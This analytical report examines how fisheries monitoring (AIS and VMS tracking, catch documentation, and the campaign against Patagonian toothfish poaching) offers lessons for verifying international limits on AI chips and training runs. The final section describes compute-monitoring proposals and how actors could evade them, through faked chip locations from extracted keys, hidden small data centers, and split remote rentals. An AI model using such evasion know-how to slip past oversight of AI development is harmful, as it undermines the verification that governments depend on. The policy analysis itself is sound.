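A vessel's track may be enough evidence for some decisions but not others. A track alone may not satisfy a court, but Panama used its reports in administrative cases, where a fisheries agency decides on a penalty without a criminal trial. Port officials can turn a vessel away on weaker evidence than a court would need, and even weaker evidence can justify an inspection.

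Outside evidence is therefore most useful before the fish leave the vessel. A report that reaches port officials a day before a vessel arrives can prompt them to inspect the vessel's hold and logbook. The same report published a year later may embarrass the owner, but officials can no longer inspect the catch.

Nongovernmental groups can usually attend RFMO meetings and present their findings, but the members decide what to do. Even the United States could not get two Chinese squid vessels blacklisted in the South Pacific over China's objection, and campaigners with the same evidence would have had even less power.

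Welch and colleagues found that an AIS gap may look deliberate when it isn't, and that even a deliberate gap may be legal. Treating a gap as proof of guilt is therefore an error, and a common one. Global Fishing Watch's *Stories and Updates* describes deliberate gaps as key evidence in an investigation of illegal fishing in a Mexican marine park, which may be reasonable if other evidence supports it.

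Gaps in VMS data can mislead in the same way. Seven vessels from Papua New Guinea had many gaps on Global Fishing Watch's map in 2024 and 2025 because their data had not come through from the original source, not because the crews were hiding. The gaps disappeared when the missing data arrived.

Other errors change where a vessel seems to have been or what it seems to have been doing. In some of Ecuador's data, Global Fishing Watch had added five hours to times that were already correct, so an investigator could place a vessel travelling at ten knots as much as 50 nautical miles from its true position. Panama's older records seem to give speed in knots, while its daily feed uses tenths of a knot. If an analyst applied the wrong conversion, a vessel travelling at 12 knots could appear to be moving at 1.2, a speed that suggests fishing. Global Fishing Watch corrected both problems as far as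 it could in 2026 and published an explanation, but Panama had yet to confirm the units.

Campaigners can also overstate a sound result. Oceana's *Roughly 75% of Industrial Fishing is Currently Undisclosed* (2024) described the 75% as "currently undetectable by authorities". But the satellite study behind the figure counted vessels missing from public tracking, and many of these may have been reporting to their governments by VMS.

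An owner accused on the basis of a vessel's track often needs private records, such as a licence, a repair bill or the original VMS data, to answer the accusation. Investigators should therefore ask the owner and the flag state for these records before publishing. An owner's refusal does not prove the accusation, because the records may also reveal fishing grounds or prices.

### Donors, data suppliers and uneven attention

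Outside investigators don't depend on fishing companies for their income, but they do depend on other funders. Global Fishing Watch received $20.4 million in 2025 and spent $24.95 million. Its largest funding commitment is $60 million over five years through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program. At the end of 2025 it had $6.9 million in reserve, enough for about 14 weeks at that year's rate of spending. If a few large donors stopped giving, governments relying on its analysis would have to replace it quickly.

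Global Fishing Watch also needs governments to keep sharing data, which gives it a reason to praise them in public and raise problems privately. This may have influenced its description of Panama as a "gold standard". Orofino and colleagues describe a more severe version of the problem in Africa, where many groups depend on both foreign donors and the goodwill of officials, and may censor themselves.

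Commercial suppliers control much of the AIS data. Global Fishing Watch used to buy it from Spire, ExactEarth and MarineTraffic, but the analytics company Kpler now owns all three. *Spire's Sale of Ship Tracking Arm alarms Users* (Marine Link, 2024) reported that some Spire customers feared Kpler would cut them off and had raised antitrust concerns with US authorities.

Kpler became Global Fishing Watch's only AIS supplier on 22 April 2026. Global Fishing Watch's *Data Vendor Transition* warns that coverage of the South China Sea fell significantly when the supplier changed. China's annual fishing ban began days later, so the two effects are difficult to separate. A journalist who compared March with May could mistake the loss of data for a drop in fishing, or for a fleet switching off its AIS transponders.

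Access to tracking data can also change when the supplier stays the same. In autumn 2026 Global Fishing Watch paused direct downloads of vessel tracks while it reviewed how to deliver them, according to its *Platform and Data Updates*. People could still view the map, but a pause like this makes it harder for a second analyst to repeat an investigation with the same data.

Investigators who use published tracking data also notice some fleets more than others, because AIS coverage is best for vessels over 24 metres, vessels from richer countries and distant-water fleets. The European Union's AIS rule makes it easy to find a large European trawler in the data when it enters a closed area. A vessel from a country with no such rule may appear only as an unnamed dot on a radar image. The number of accusations against each flag therefore depends partly on which vessels transmit, and is a poor measure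 of which fleets break the rules most.

Publicity also works better on some governments than on others. Panama was under pressure from European warnings, but Coca reported in 2022 that Global Fishing Watch had failed to persuade China to share data or act on its findings. Gregory Poling, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Coca that China's fleets are in the South China Sea partly to assert its territorial claims, so bad publicity would not make China withdraw them.

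### What outsiders cannot see

Outside investigators often cannot tell whether the activity they observe is legal, because they do not have access to the vessels' licences. Orofino and colleagues cite a study of Pacific tuna fisheries in which researchers could not verify the legality of 68 percent of the meetings they observed between vessels. Governments could solve much of this problem by publishing lists of licences and authorized transfers, which reveal less about a company's fishing grounds than its vessels' tracks do. Panama already publishes licences and sanction proceedings for its international fleet.

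The catch itself is harder to see. Officials can compare a vessel's track with its logbook and landings, but outsiders usually have only the track. In fisheries off the northeastern United States, researchers used VMS to work out where landed fish had been caught, though the fish still had to be weighed first. When vessels had fished in several areas, this method was more accurate than relying on logbooks.

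Crew members can tell investigators about fish that nobody logged, including discards. Their accounts may justify an inspection, but a few witnesses cannot establish a fleet's total catch. To let outsiders check whether a country stayed within its quota, its government would have to publish landings and transfers for each vessel, and companies would probably resist that even more than releasing their tracks.

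## Patagonian toothfish: the methods used together

Governments, licensed companies and campaigners have used nearly all of these methods against vessels that poached Patagonian toothfish around Antarctica. At the peak in 1997, poachers caught several times as much as licensed vessels did. Ten years later, the official estimate of the illegal catch was about 90 percent lower.

### A valuable fish in remote waters

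The Patagonian toothfish is a large, long-lived fish that longliners catch in deep water around the islands and ridges of the Southern Ocean and off southern South America. Restaurants often sell it as Chilean sea bass. CCAMLR, the body that manages fishing around Antarctica, sets catch limits for it and for the closely related Antarctic toothfish. CCAMLR's area covers about 35 million square kilometres, but many of the best grounds are near a few islands where France, Australia, South Africa and the United Kingdom control fishing.

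Soviet longliners began fishing for toothfish around South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, in the 1988/89 season. CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme* dates the first signs of illegal catches to 1993. The stocks were almost untouched, poachers could sell the fish for about $5 a kilogram, and patrol ships were unlikely to find the poachers. By 1996 they had reached the southern Indian Ocean. Miller's *Patagonian Toothfish* (2004), written while he worked for CCAMLR, reports more than 40 illegal vessels in South Africa's waters around the Prince Edward Islands in the 1997/98 season.

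As controls tightened in one place, the poachers moved east to the next, from the Prince Edward Islands to the French islands of Crozet and Kerguelen, then to Australia's Heard and McDonald Islands. Starting in about 2000, they moved to banks on the high seas farther south. Their baited hooks also drowned seabirds. New Zealand's government put the toll at 175,000 to 250,000 birds in a statement that Scoop published in November 1999. These deaths help to explain why conservation groups took up a problem of fisheries enforcement.

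### How large was the illegal catch?

CCAMLR estimated the illegal catch from the vessels that patrols and licensed crews saw:

illegal catch = vessels × trips per year × days fished per trip × catch per day

CCAMLR estimated poachers' daily catch from that of the nearest licensed fishery. If patrols identify six poaching vessels that each make two trips a year and fish for 40 days per trip, and licensed longliners nearby catch 5 tonnes a day each, the estimate is 2,400 tonnes. If the patrols saw only half of the poachers, the true figure is 4,800 tonnes. A government could therefore lower the estimate by cutting its patrols, without any change in poaching. CCAMLR also used recovered fishing gear, undocumented landings and trade statistics, but Miller describes the results as coarse.

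TRAFFIC, a group that monitors wildlife trade, worked back from trade statistics instead and got much higher figures. The table shows TRAFFIC's estimate alongside official ones and a recent figure from the Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO), which represents licensed companies.

| Period | Illegal catch (tonnes) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | About 35,000 | CCAMLR data on sightings and undocumented landings |
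| 1999/2000 | 8,500 | CCAMLR's estimate at the time |
| 1999/2000 | 21,500 to 33,800 | TRAFFIC's analysis of trade |
| 2006/07 | 3,615 | CCAMLR's estimate |
| Each year since 2016 | Under 250 | COLTO's own estimate |

Trade statistics can overstate the catch, because a country may record the same fish as an import and again as a processed export. Customs officers may also record other kinds of sea bass as toothfish. But the trade figures include fish from poachers whom no patrol saw, so the true catch for 1999/2000 may well lie between the two estimates.

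Sources also disagree about how the illegal catch compared with the legal one. Agnew (2000), in *The illegal and unregulated fishery for toothfish in the Southern Ocean*, puts it at four times the regulated catch in 1997. CCAMLR's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing* gives more than six times the reported catch for an unspecified part of the 1990s. The Australian Antarctic Division's *A history of the Patagonian toothfish fishery* suggests two to three times, but compares it with the entire legal catch, not just the catch from fisheries that CCAMLR regulated. By any of these estimates, scientists relying only on licensed vessels' reports would have missed most of the catch.

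### What governments did

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Inspections at sea of members' vessels |
| 1992 | Scheme for international observers, later compulsory in all toothfish fisheries that CCAMLR regulates |
| 1997 | Formal procedure for blacklisting vessels |
| 1997 to 1999 | France and Australia arrest 18 vessels around their islands |
| May 2000 | Catch documentation scheme takes effect |
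| By 2002 | Compulsory VMS on licensed toothfish vessels, and port inspections of vessels landing toothfish |

Observers on these vessels have to come from a different CCAMLR member than the flag state. This avoids a weakness of longline observers in the Pacific, who often work for the government whose fleet they watch. CCAMLR also asked its observers to report other vessels they saw, so each licensed longliner also served as a lookout in waters that patrols rarely visited.

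VMS and observers made it harder for a licensed crew to exceed its quota or pass off a poacher's fish as its own, though they could not directly stop poachers, who carried neither. Without these checks, a document stating that a licensed vessel had caught the fish would have been weak evidence.

Blacklisting was meant to keep known poachers out of business. CCAMLR's members may not license a listed vessel or transfer fish with it, and should generally keep it out of their ports. But the effect could be limited. According to CCAMLR's list, members added the *Challenge*, previously the *Perseverance* and the *Mila*, in 2006, and patrols saw it on the same high-seas bank again in February 2008.

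### The toothfish document scheme

Countries in the catch documentation scheme refuse toothfish without a validated document, and each export needs its own document. The scheme applies to toothfish caught anywhere in the world. The species also lives outside CCAMLR's area, so if the scheme had covered only Antarctic catches, a captain could have avoided it by claiming to have fished a little farther north. The scheme also covered an unusually large share of the market. FAO's *Trade related measures to combat unregulated fishing* puts the main importers' share at about 90 percent, and all of them except Canada had joined.

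Poachers responded by falsifying documents or declaring that their fish came from legal fishing grounds. CCAMLR's members doubted catches declared as coming from the high seas of the western Indian Ocean and called for checks against VMS data. A port or importing country can ask the flag state for the vessel's track, but this helps only if the flag state is honest. In 2003 the Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean* accused Uruguay and Russia, both members of CCAMLR, of validating documents for illegal catches.

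CCAMLR then developed an electronic version in which officials issue documents through a central database. This makes documents very hard to forge and lets officials in different countries compare records almost immediately.

### Three pursuits

A coastal state may chase a foreign vessel out of its exclusive economic zone and arrest it on the high seas, but the chase must start in the zone and continue without a break. Australia twice arrested vessels this way after chasing them from the waters around Heard Island.

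In March 2001 an Australian patrol found the *South Tomi*, a longliner registered in Togo, chased it for about two weeks and arrested it off South Africa with South African help. Australia confiscated the vessel and more than 100 tonnes of toothfish. The A$136,000 fine was the largest under Australia's fisheries law at the time, but the fish alone were worth about US$500,000 at Miller's figure of $5,000 a tonne. Losing the vessel and its catch was therefore a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

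In August 2003 Australia pursued the Uruguayan vessel *Viarsa 1* for 21 days and about 3,900 nautical miles. South Africa and the United Kingdom helped to stop it in the South Atlantic. CCAMLR's history describes the vessel as "spotted fishing illegally", but a jury in Perth acquitted its crew in 2005. The case was largely circumstantial. Neither the toothfish in the hold nor the crew's flight from a patrol proved that they had caught the fish inside Australia's zone.

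The acquittal shows how much harder it is to convict than to arrest. The owner still suffered a loss, because Australia seized the vessel and set a bond of A$5 million for its release.

The *Thunder* had evaded governments for years. Australian ships saw it in CCAMLR's area in 2006/07, when it was called the *Typhoon*. According to Scoop's *Sea Shepherd Intercepts Toothfish Poachers*, officials refused it entry at Penang in Malaysia and at Bali in 2013, after it tried to unload a catch worth millions of dollars. CCAMLR had also blacklisted it, and Interpol had issued a notice about it. It still returned to Antarctic waters.

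Sea Shepherd's ship *Bob Barker* found the *Thunder* there in December 2014. The campaigners had no power to arrest anyone, so they followed it and reported its position. The pursuit lasted 110 days, the longest of the three, and ended in April 2015 when the *Thunder* sank off São Tomé and Príncipe, in West Africa. Sea Shepherd rescued the crew and suspected that the captain had sunk the ship to destroy evidence. That October, a court in São Tomé convicted the captain and two other officers on charges that included forgery and pollution. The court could not convict them of poaching in Antarctica because that was outside its jurisdiction.

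### Going after the owners

The most successful action against owners targeted Hout Bay Fishing, a South African company. South Africa fined it 40 million rand for offences involving toothfish, revoked its licences and closed it down. The United States then charged people connected to the company with conspiracy to smuggle fish. The main defendants pleaded guilty in March 2004 and forfeited $5 million. American prosecutors did not need an arrest at sea because somebody had brought the fish into the United States.

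Spain had less success. Its case against Vidal Armadores, which owned several vessels that had fished for toothfish, failed on a point of law, according to MercoPress' *Vidal Armadores S.A*. FiskerForum's *Vidal off the hook* reported the outcome in January 2017. A CCAMLR measure directs members to act against their own nationals, but they can do so only if their domestic law allows it. In 2025 the European Union reported that a Spanish investigation of someone involved with another blacklisted vessel, the *El Shaddai*, had run out of time.

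Vessels can also outlast the companies that owned them. Hout Bay Fishing once owned the *Cobija*, which then had a different name. CCAMLR blacklisted the vessel in 2023 for unauthorized fishing in 2017, 2018 and 2020, long after South Africa had closed the company.

### Why did poaching fall?

Österblom and Bodin (2012) surveyed the organizations that worked against toothfish poaching. In *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing*, they attribute the decline in poaching to cooperation in enforcing the rules and reject a shrinking market as the cause. Price data support their rejection of the market explanation, because the price rose from about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to about $30 in recent years, which should have attracted more poachers.

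Depleted stocks are a more serious rival explanation. Poachers had badly damaged the stock around the Prince Edward Islands, and Miller accepts that some grounds may have become too poor to be worth the trip. But if toothfish had become scarce everywhere, licensed catches would have fallen too, and in CCAMLR's area they stayed generally stable while illegal catches fell. Depletion probably explains why poachers left particular islands, but it does not adequately explain why most of them left the Southern Ocean.

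The effects of the patrols and the document scheme are harder to separate, because the answer depends on which estimate of the illegal catch is right. By CCAMLR's estimate, the catch had fallen from about 35,000 tonnes to 8,500 by the 1999/2000 season, and the scheme took effect only in May 2000. That drop was more than four-fifths of the total decline to 2006/07, so arrests and publicity would have caused most of the decline. Miller also cites a suggestion that poachers began to withdraw while governments were still negotiating the scheme. But if TRAFFIC's upper estimate of 33,800 tonnes is right, poaching had hardly fallen before the scheme began, and the scheme could have caused most of the decline. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same waters.

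The measures also reinforced each other. Miller reports that toothfish without valid documents sold for at least 20 percent less. Suppose a poacher spends $700,000 on a voyage and catches 200 tonnes, which would sell for $5,000 a tonne with valid documents. The vessel is worth $2 million, and patrols have a 5 percent chance of seizing it along with the catch. The poacher would make an average profit of $100,000 if only the 20 percent discount applied and $150,000 if only the patrols did, but would lose an average of $40,000 with both.

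| Measures in place | Expected result of a trip |
|---|---|
| None | $300,000 profit |
| Patrols only | $150,000 profit |
| 20 percent lower price only | $100,000 profit |
| Both | $40,000 loss |

A modest price penalty and an occasional arrest make the trip unprofitable only when combined. At today's price of about $30,000 a tonne, the expected profit under both measures would be about $3.8 million if costs had not changed, so they would deter almost nobody. If poaching is still as low as the industry believes, poachers probably find it hard to sell the fish at all, or face a much greater risk of losing the vessel.

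Poachers were taking the fish on which licensed companies' quotas depended, so the companies spent about $2 million over a short period on investigating and reducing poaching. In 1997 the Tasmanian Conservation Trust set up a monitoring group called ISOFISH with money from licensed fishers and the Australian government. According to COLTO, ISOFISH's reports named poaching vessels, the ports they used and their changes of flag. Governments could then act on information that diplomats might have been reluctant to publish.

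Both the companies and the campaigners had reasons to exaggerate the threat and their own contribution. The survey by Österblom and Bodin has a similar limitation, because its respondents had helped to build the system they were rating. Österblom and Bodin identified 117 cooperating organizations, of which 42 replied. Respondents ranked CCAMLR's secretariat as the most important body and COLTO second, and 31 of 45 ratings called the document scheme critical, compared with 21 for the blacklist. Their answers are better evidence of how the system worked than of how much poaching each part prevented.

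### Gillnets, false positions and missing estimates

Many of the remaining poachers switched from longlines to gillnets, which hang in the water like walls and entangle fish. CCAMLR prohibits gillnets. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing* notes that they also catch many other animals, and that lost or abandoned nets keep killing fish.

Gillnets also made the official estimates less reliable, because a licensed longliner's catch is a poor guide to what a gillnet takes. As poachers became rarer, each estimate also relied on only a few sightings. COLTO notes that there have been no official estimates since 2011. The evidence for the decline to 2010 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that poaching has stayed low since.

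Poachers could still change flags, and a tracked vessel could be away from its reported position. In 2020 a New Zealand air patrol photographed the Russian longliner *Palmer* in a closed part of the Ross Sea, while its VMS data put it hundreds of miles away. Russia disputed the evidence. CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance* (2025) records that Russia was still asking for the photographs' original metadata five years later, while New Zealand maintained that it had supplied comprehensive data and images.

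### The position in 2025 and 2026

The latest inspections and patrols found little poaching. CCAMLR members reported no sightings of blacklisted vessels in its area in the 2024/25 season. New Zealand's aircraft observed 13 vessels in the Ross Sea region and found no violations. Members carried out 124 port inspections and 24 inspections at sea, and the secretariat found no fraudulent catch documents.

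These results are encouraging, but a few patrols cannot search 35 million square kilometres. Members are still trying to trace unidentified fishing gear found in the area, which could have come from licensed vessels or poachers. The *Cobija* is another reason for caution, because CCAMLR did not list it until three years after the last fishing it was accused of.

CCAMLR's *2025/26 Contracting Party IUU Vessel List* (2025), which covers members' own vessels, is empty, but this is weak evidence that those vessels all followed the rules. A flag state can block a listing at CCAMLR, as China did in the South Pacific. In 2025 Argentina wanted to list two British longliners, the *Argos Helena* and the *Nordic Prince*. Neither government disputes that the vessels fished around South Georgia, which both countries claim. Russia blocked CCAMLR's catch limit there in 2021, and there has been none since.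 Argentina argues that all fishing for toothfish there is therefore illegal. The United Kingdom says its licences are lawful, and it refused the listing.

Gillnets have reappeared just outside CCAMLR's area. The *Altar 11*, registered in Ecuador, has used them to catch toothfish in the southwest Atlantic since March 2025. COLTO warned of links to a known poacher. Its sister ship, the *Altar 45*, had applied to fish in the Ross Sea. The compliance committee asked Ecuador for assurances about the *Altar 45*'s owners and gear, and recommended excluding toothfish caught with gillnets from the document scheme. The exclusion would close the main markets to the *Altar 11* even though it fishes outside CCAMLR's waters.

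In 2025 members also agreed that fishing vessels may transfer catch only to carriers on a new register, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Governments left the 2026 meeting without new marine reserves or revised fishing rules, according to Heilprin's *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (2026). That dispute mainly concerned krill, but new controls on toothfish also require consensus.

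### Why this success is hard to copy

The islands gave wealthy governments a legal right to make arrests near the best fishing grounds and a reason to pay for patrols. Österblom and Bodin report that Australia spent $270 million on armed enforcement, more than the estimated $150 million value of the entire illegal catch in its peak year. On the high seas, a patrol usually must leave punishment to the flag state, and few governments would spend this much to protect fish that mostly benefit other countries.

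Toothfish was also expensive enough to justify a document for every landing, and a few countries bought most of it. The licensed industry was small, so its members could organize and would gain directly if poaching fell. A cheaper fish caught by thousands of vessels and sold in dozens of countries would be much harder to trace. Bluefin tuna shares the high price and concentrated market, but few other species do.

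Most important, many of the poachers were outsiders whom CCAMLR's members could agree to exclude. Some members registered poaching vessels or had citizens who owned them, which slowed the response. But members have found it much harder to act when a government openly defends its own vessels, as Russia did with the *Palmer* and the United Kingdom has done around South Georgia. In tuna and squid fisheries, the vessels that need checking mostly come from the same countries whose governments write the rules.

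## Lessons for monitoring AI chips and training runs

An agreement to limit AI would share a weakness of the tuna and squid agreements, because the two countries that most need checking, the United States and China, would also write the rules. Governments have not reached such an agreement, but researchers have drafted some. The drafts rely mainly on tracking the specialized chips used to train AI models.

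### Chips, training runs and FLOP

During a training run, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside an AI model until it does well on a huge set of examples. This takes so much arithmetic that developers spread it over thousands of AI chips, usually in one data center. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) operations a second.

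Governments care about what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A limit on FLOP is a substitute for a limit on capability, much as a limit on fishing days is a substitute for a limit on catch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for controlling computing power: large training runs use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, governments can deny chips to buyers, and regulators can measure computing power in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But regulators rely on the developers' own figures, as fisheries bodies often rely on members' catch reports.

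The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that AI far smarter than people would probably kill everyone. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. Some existing models would have exceeded the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

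Scher and colleagues take their precedents mostly from nuclear, chemical and naval treaties, so the comparisons with fishing below are inferences. The table pairs fishing methods with the most similar AI proposals and gives Ansari's ratings of how ready those proposals were in April 2026. "Near-term" means engineers could build the system without fundamental research, and "needs research" means nobody has a working prototype.

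| Fishing method | Nearest AI proposal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel register | Chip register | Near-term |
| VMS | Location checks by software on the chip | Near-term |
| Satellite detection of dark vessels | Detection of data centers by power use | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Observers and boardings | On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Controls on transshipment | Identity checks on customers who rent chips | Near-term |
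| Port controls | Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Usable now |
| Weighing the catch | A meter on the chip that counts operations | Needs research |

### A register of chips

The draft agreement covers every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move these groups into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so an owner could not report working chips as scrap.

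Chips are easier to count than vessels in one respect, because they normally stay in the same building. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing. If inspectors look for 300 of the chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

But 1,000 chips are more than 60 times the number the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. If only 17 were missing, inspectors would have to look for about 16,000 chips to have the same chance of noticing. A fisheries agency can tolerate losing track of 0.017 percent of its fleet, but the same share of the chips is 17, which could form an illegal cluster under the draft.

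A register of only new chips would be easier to set up, because factories could supply the serial numbers. Scher and colleagues reject this option because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips are a shrinking share of the world's total. They also wouldn't rely on owners to report their chips, because each government would suspect the other of hiding some.

### Location reports

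A VMS unit works out its own position and reports it. The main proposal for chips instead uses servers in known places to measure how far away a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

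This method has an advantage over VMS because a false GPS signal can't make a chip seem closer to a server than it is, and delays can only make it seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, much like copying a VMS unit's identity onto a second unit. The draft agreement therefore relies on physical access instead of remote location checks until better chips exist. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

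A more important difference from VMS is that a fishing vessel's track gives officials some idea of what the vessel is doing, while a chip stays in the same place whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or switched off. Location reports can support export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in, but they contain no evidence about training.

### Undeclared data centers

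Some chips will be missing from any register, so governments would also look for undeclared data centers. They could use satellite images, electricity records, heat signatures, sales records and informants. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

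Satellite radar has a similar weakness, since it detects nearly all large fishing vessels but misses many small ones. Missing a small chip site matters more, because a small boat catches few fish, while 1,000 chips running at 40 percent of full speed would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. A site that intelligence agencies might not find could therefore break the agreement within a month.

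Researchers have also tested radar more thoroughly. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training runs from power use, and noted that climate models and other scientific computing can look similar. Like a dark vessel, an unexplained heat source is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof of a violation.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than data centers. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Few companies make the chips, so a government can track the chips from the factory. The fishing evidence supports this priority, because matching satellite detections to vessels is much easier when officials already have a full list of vessels and their positions.

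### Inspectors in the data center

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Under the draft, inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic would continuously monitor declared sites. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to supply its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

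When inspectors board fishing vessels on the high seas, some countries' inspectors report far more violations than others', and outsiders can't tell who is right. Monitoring of AI chips would avoid this problem if American and Chinese inspectors examined the same chips at the same site and reported separately, because any disagreement would be visible.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied who carried out inspections in past arms control, using data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 percent of the time. These institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

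One proposal would create a new organization for AI, whose first layer of oversight would be continuous monitoring of data such as electricity use and chip exports. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site when something looked wrong or a member asked. Some unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have avoided demanding inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. Fisheries bodies have the same problem, as when China blocked the blacklisting of two of its squid vessels.

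The MIRI draft could run into that problem too. An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The article that sets up the council requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions, so as written it appears to let either country veto an inspection of its own data centers. Automatic triggers would avoid this, but both countries would have to agree to them first.

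Inspectors inside a data center have a harder job than fisheries observers, who can see a marlin on the deck. The inspectors see racks of identical machines that could be training a medical model or a cyberweapon, and telling which takes rare skills. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

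Secrecy is also a harder problem for data centers than for fishing boats, because an inspector might steal a model worth billions of dollars or learn about military work, while a fishing observer might reveal a good fishing ground. The draft therefore gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and uses more automated checks there. This would give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to call a site sensitive.

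### Resale and remote rental

Longliners transfer fish to carriers at sea, and chip owners can similarly sell their chips to a buyer elsewhere. The MIRI draft requires approval and at least 14 days' notice before any transfer, and inspectors could watch. The WCPFC requires only 36 hours' notice. The MIRI rule would also be easier to apply, because owners rarely need to move chips in a hurry. Analysts can already use customs data to look for chips that reach a restricted country through a third country.

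Renting is harder to detect because the chip never moves. A developer in one country can send work over the internet to a data center in another. Software can flag a meeting between two fishing vessels from their tracks, but remote rental may leave little evidence outside the provider's own records. Those records are still fairly good evidence of how much computing customers used, because providers bill by chips and hours and so have a commercial reason to count accurately, as fish buyers do.

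The usual proposal is to make computing providers verify their customers' identities. A customer could still split a large training run among several providers so that none sees the total. Officials have the reverse problem when a carrier takes fish from several longliners, because they know the total weight but not each vessel's share. In both cases, someone has to collect and compare all the records. Providers that compete or work under different governments have little reason to share theirs.

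The United States has tried to control remote access to AI chips. According to Ansari, a 2023 executive order included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Proposed export rules were also meant to stop restricted buyers from renting computing power they are not allowed to buy. The United States imposes these controls unilaterally, so they give China no way to check American companies. An agreement between the two countries would need rules that both could verify.

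### The few chip factories

Ports are useful to fisheries inspectors because most fish have to come ashore. Chip factories are an even better place to check, because officials can record each chip before anyone can hide it. Under the draft, inspectors would follow chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation at a declared site. A factory that did not accept monitoring would have to stop making AI chips.

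This is practical because so few companies make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Buyers of advanced chips have much less choice than fishing captains, who can often switch ports if they dislike one, as Chinese squid vessels did when Peru tightened its rules.

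Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines already use this bottleneck. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded in limiting the spread of the best chips, although some reach restricted buyers through other countries. But export controls can encourage the restricted country to build its own industry. Experts disagree about how far behind China's chipmakers are, and a monitoring system that relied on TSMC and ASML would weaken as the Chinese companies caught up.

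Taiwan is outside the Port State Measures Agreement, and it would also be a difficulty for monitoring AI chips and training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it accepts international inspections without having joined the main treaty.

### Why location and number are not enough

Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Inspectors have counted the chips, and location reports confirm that none of them moved. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. The size of the run is:

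FLOP = chips × operations per second × seconds × share of full speed achieved

Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so they never reach full speed for long. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. If the chips average 40 percent of full speed, the run uses:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 20 percent, it uses about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The first run exceeds the limit by more than half and the second complies, yet the register and the location reports are identical for both. A run reaches the limit at about 26 percent, and location data cannot show whether the company was above or below that level.

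The share of full speed plays the same part as the catch rate in fishing, and tracking can't measure either one. For AI there is a further uncertainty, because the same 10,000 chips might have done no training at all and only been used for inference, which means running a finished model for customers.

Counting chips can be enough when there are very few. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an inspector who finds only 16 can nearly rule out a banned run at that site. Similarly, VMS can confirm that a fleet kept within a catch limit if it shows no fishing at all. Chips that inspectors have seen switched off are equally easy to check.

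### Checking what the chips did

One way to check how chips are used is to make the data center account for their time. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. A training run that uses the chips at 40 percent of full speed needs about 13.9 million chip-hours to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator can prove that the chips spent more than 7.7 million chip-hours, or 36 percent of the total, on other work, too few remain for a run to violate the limit.

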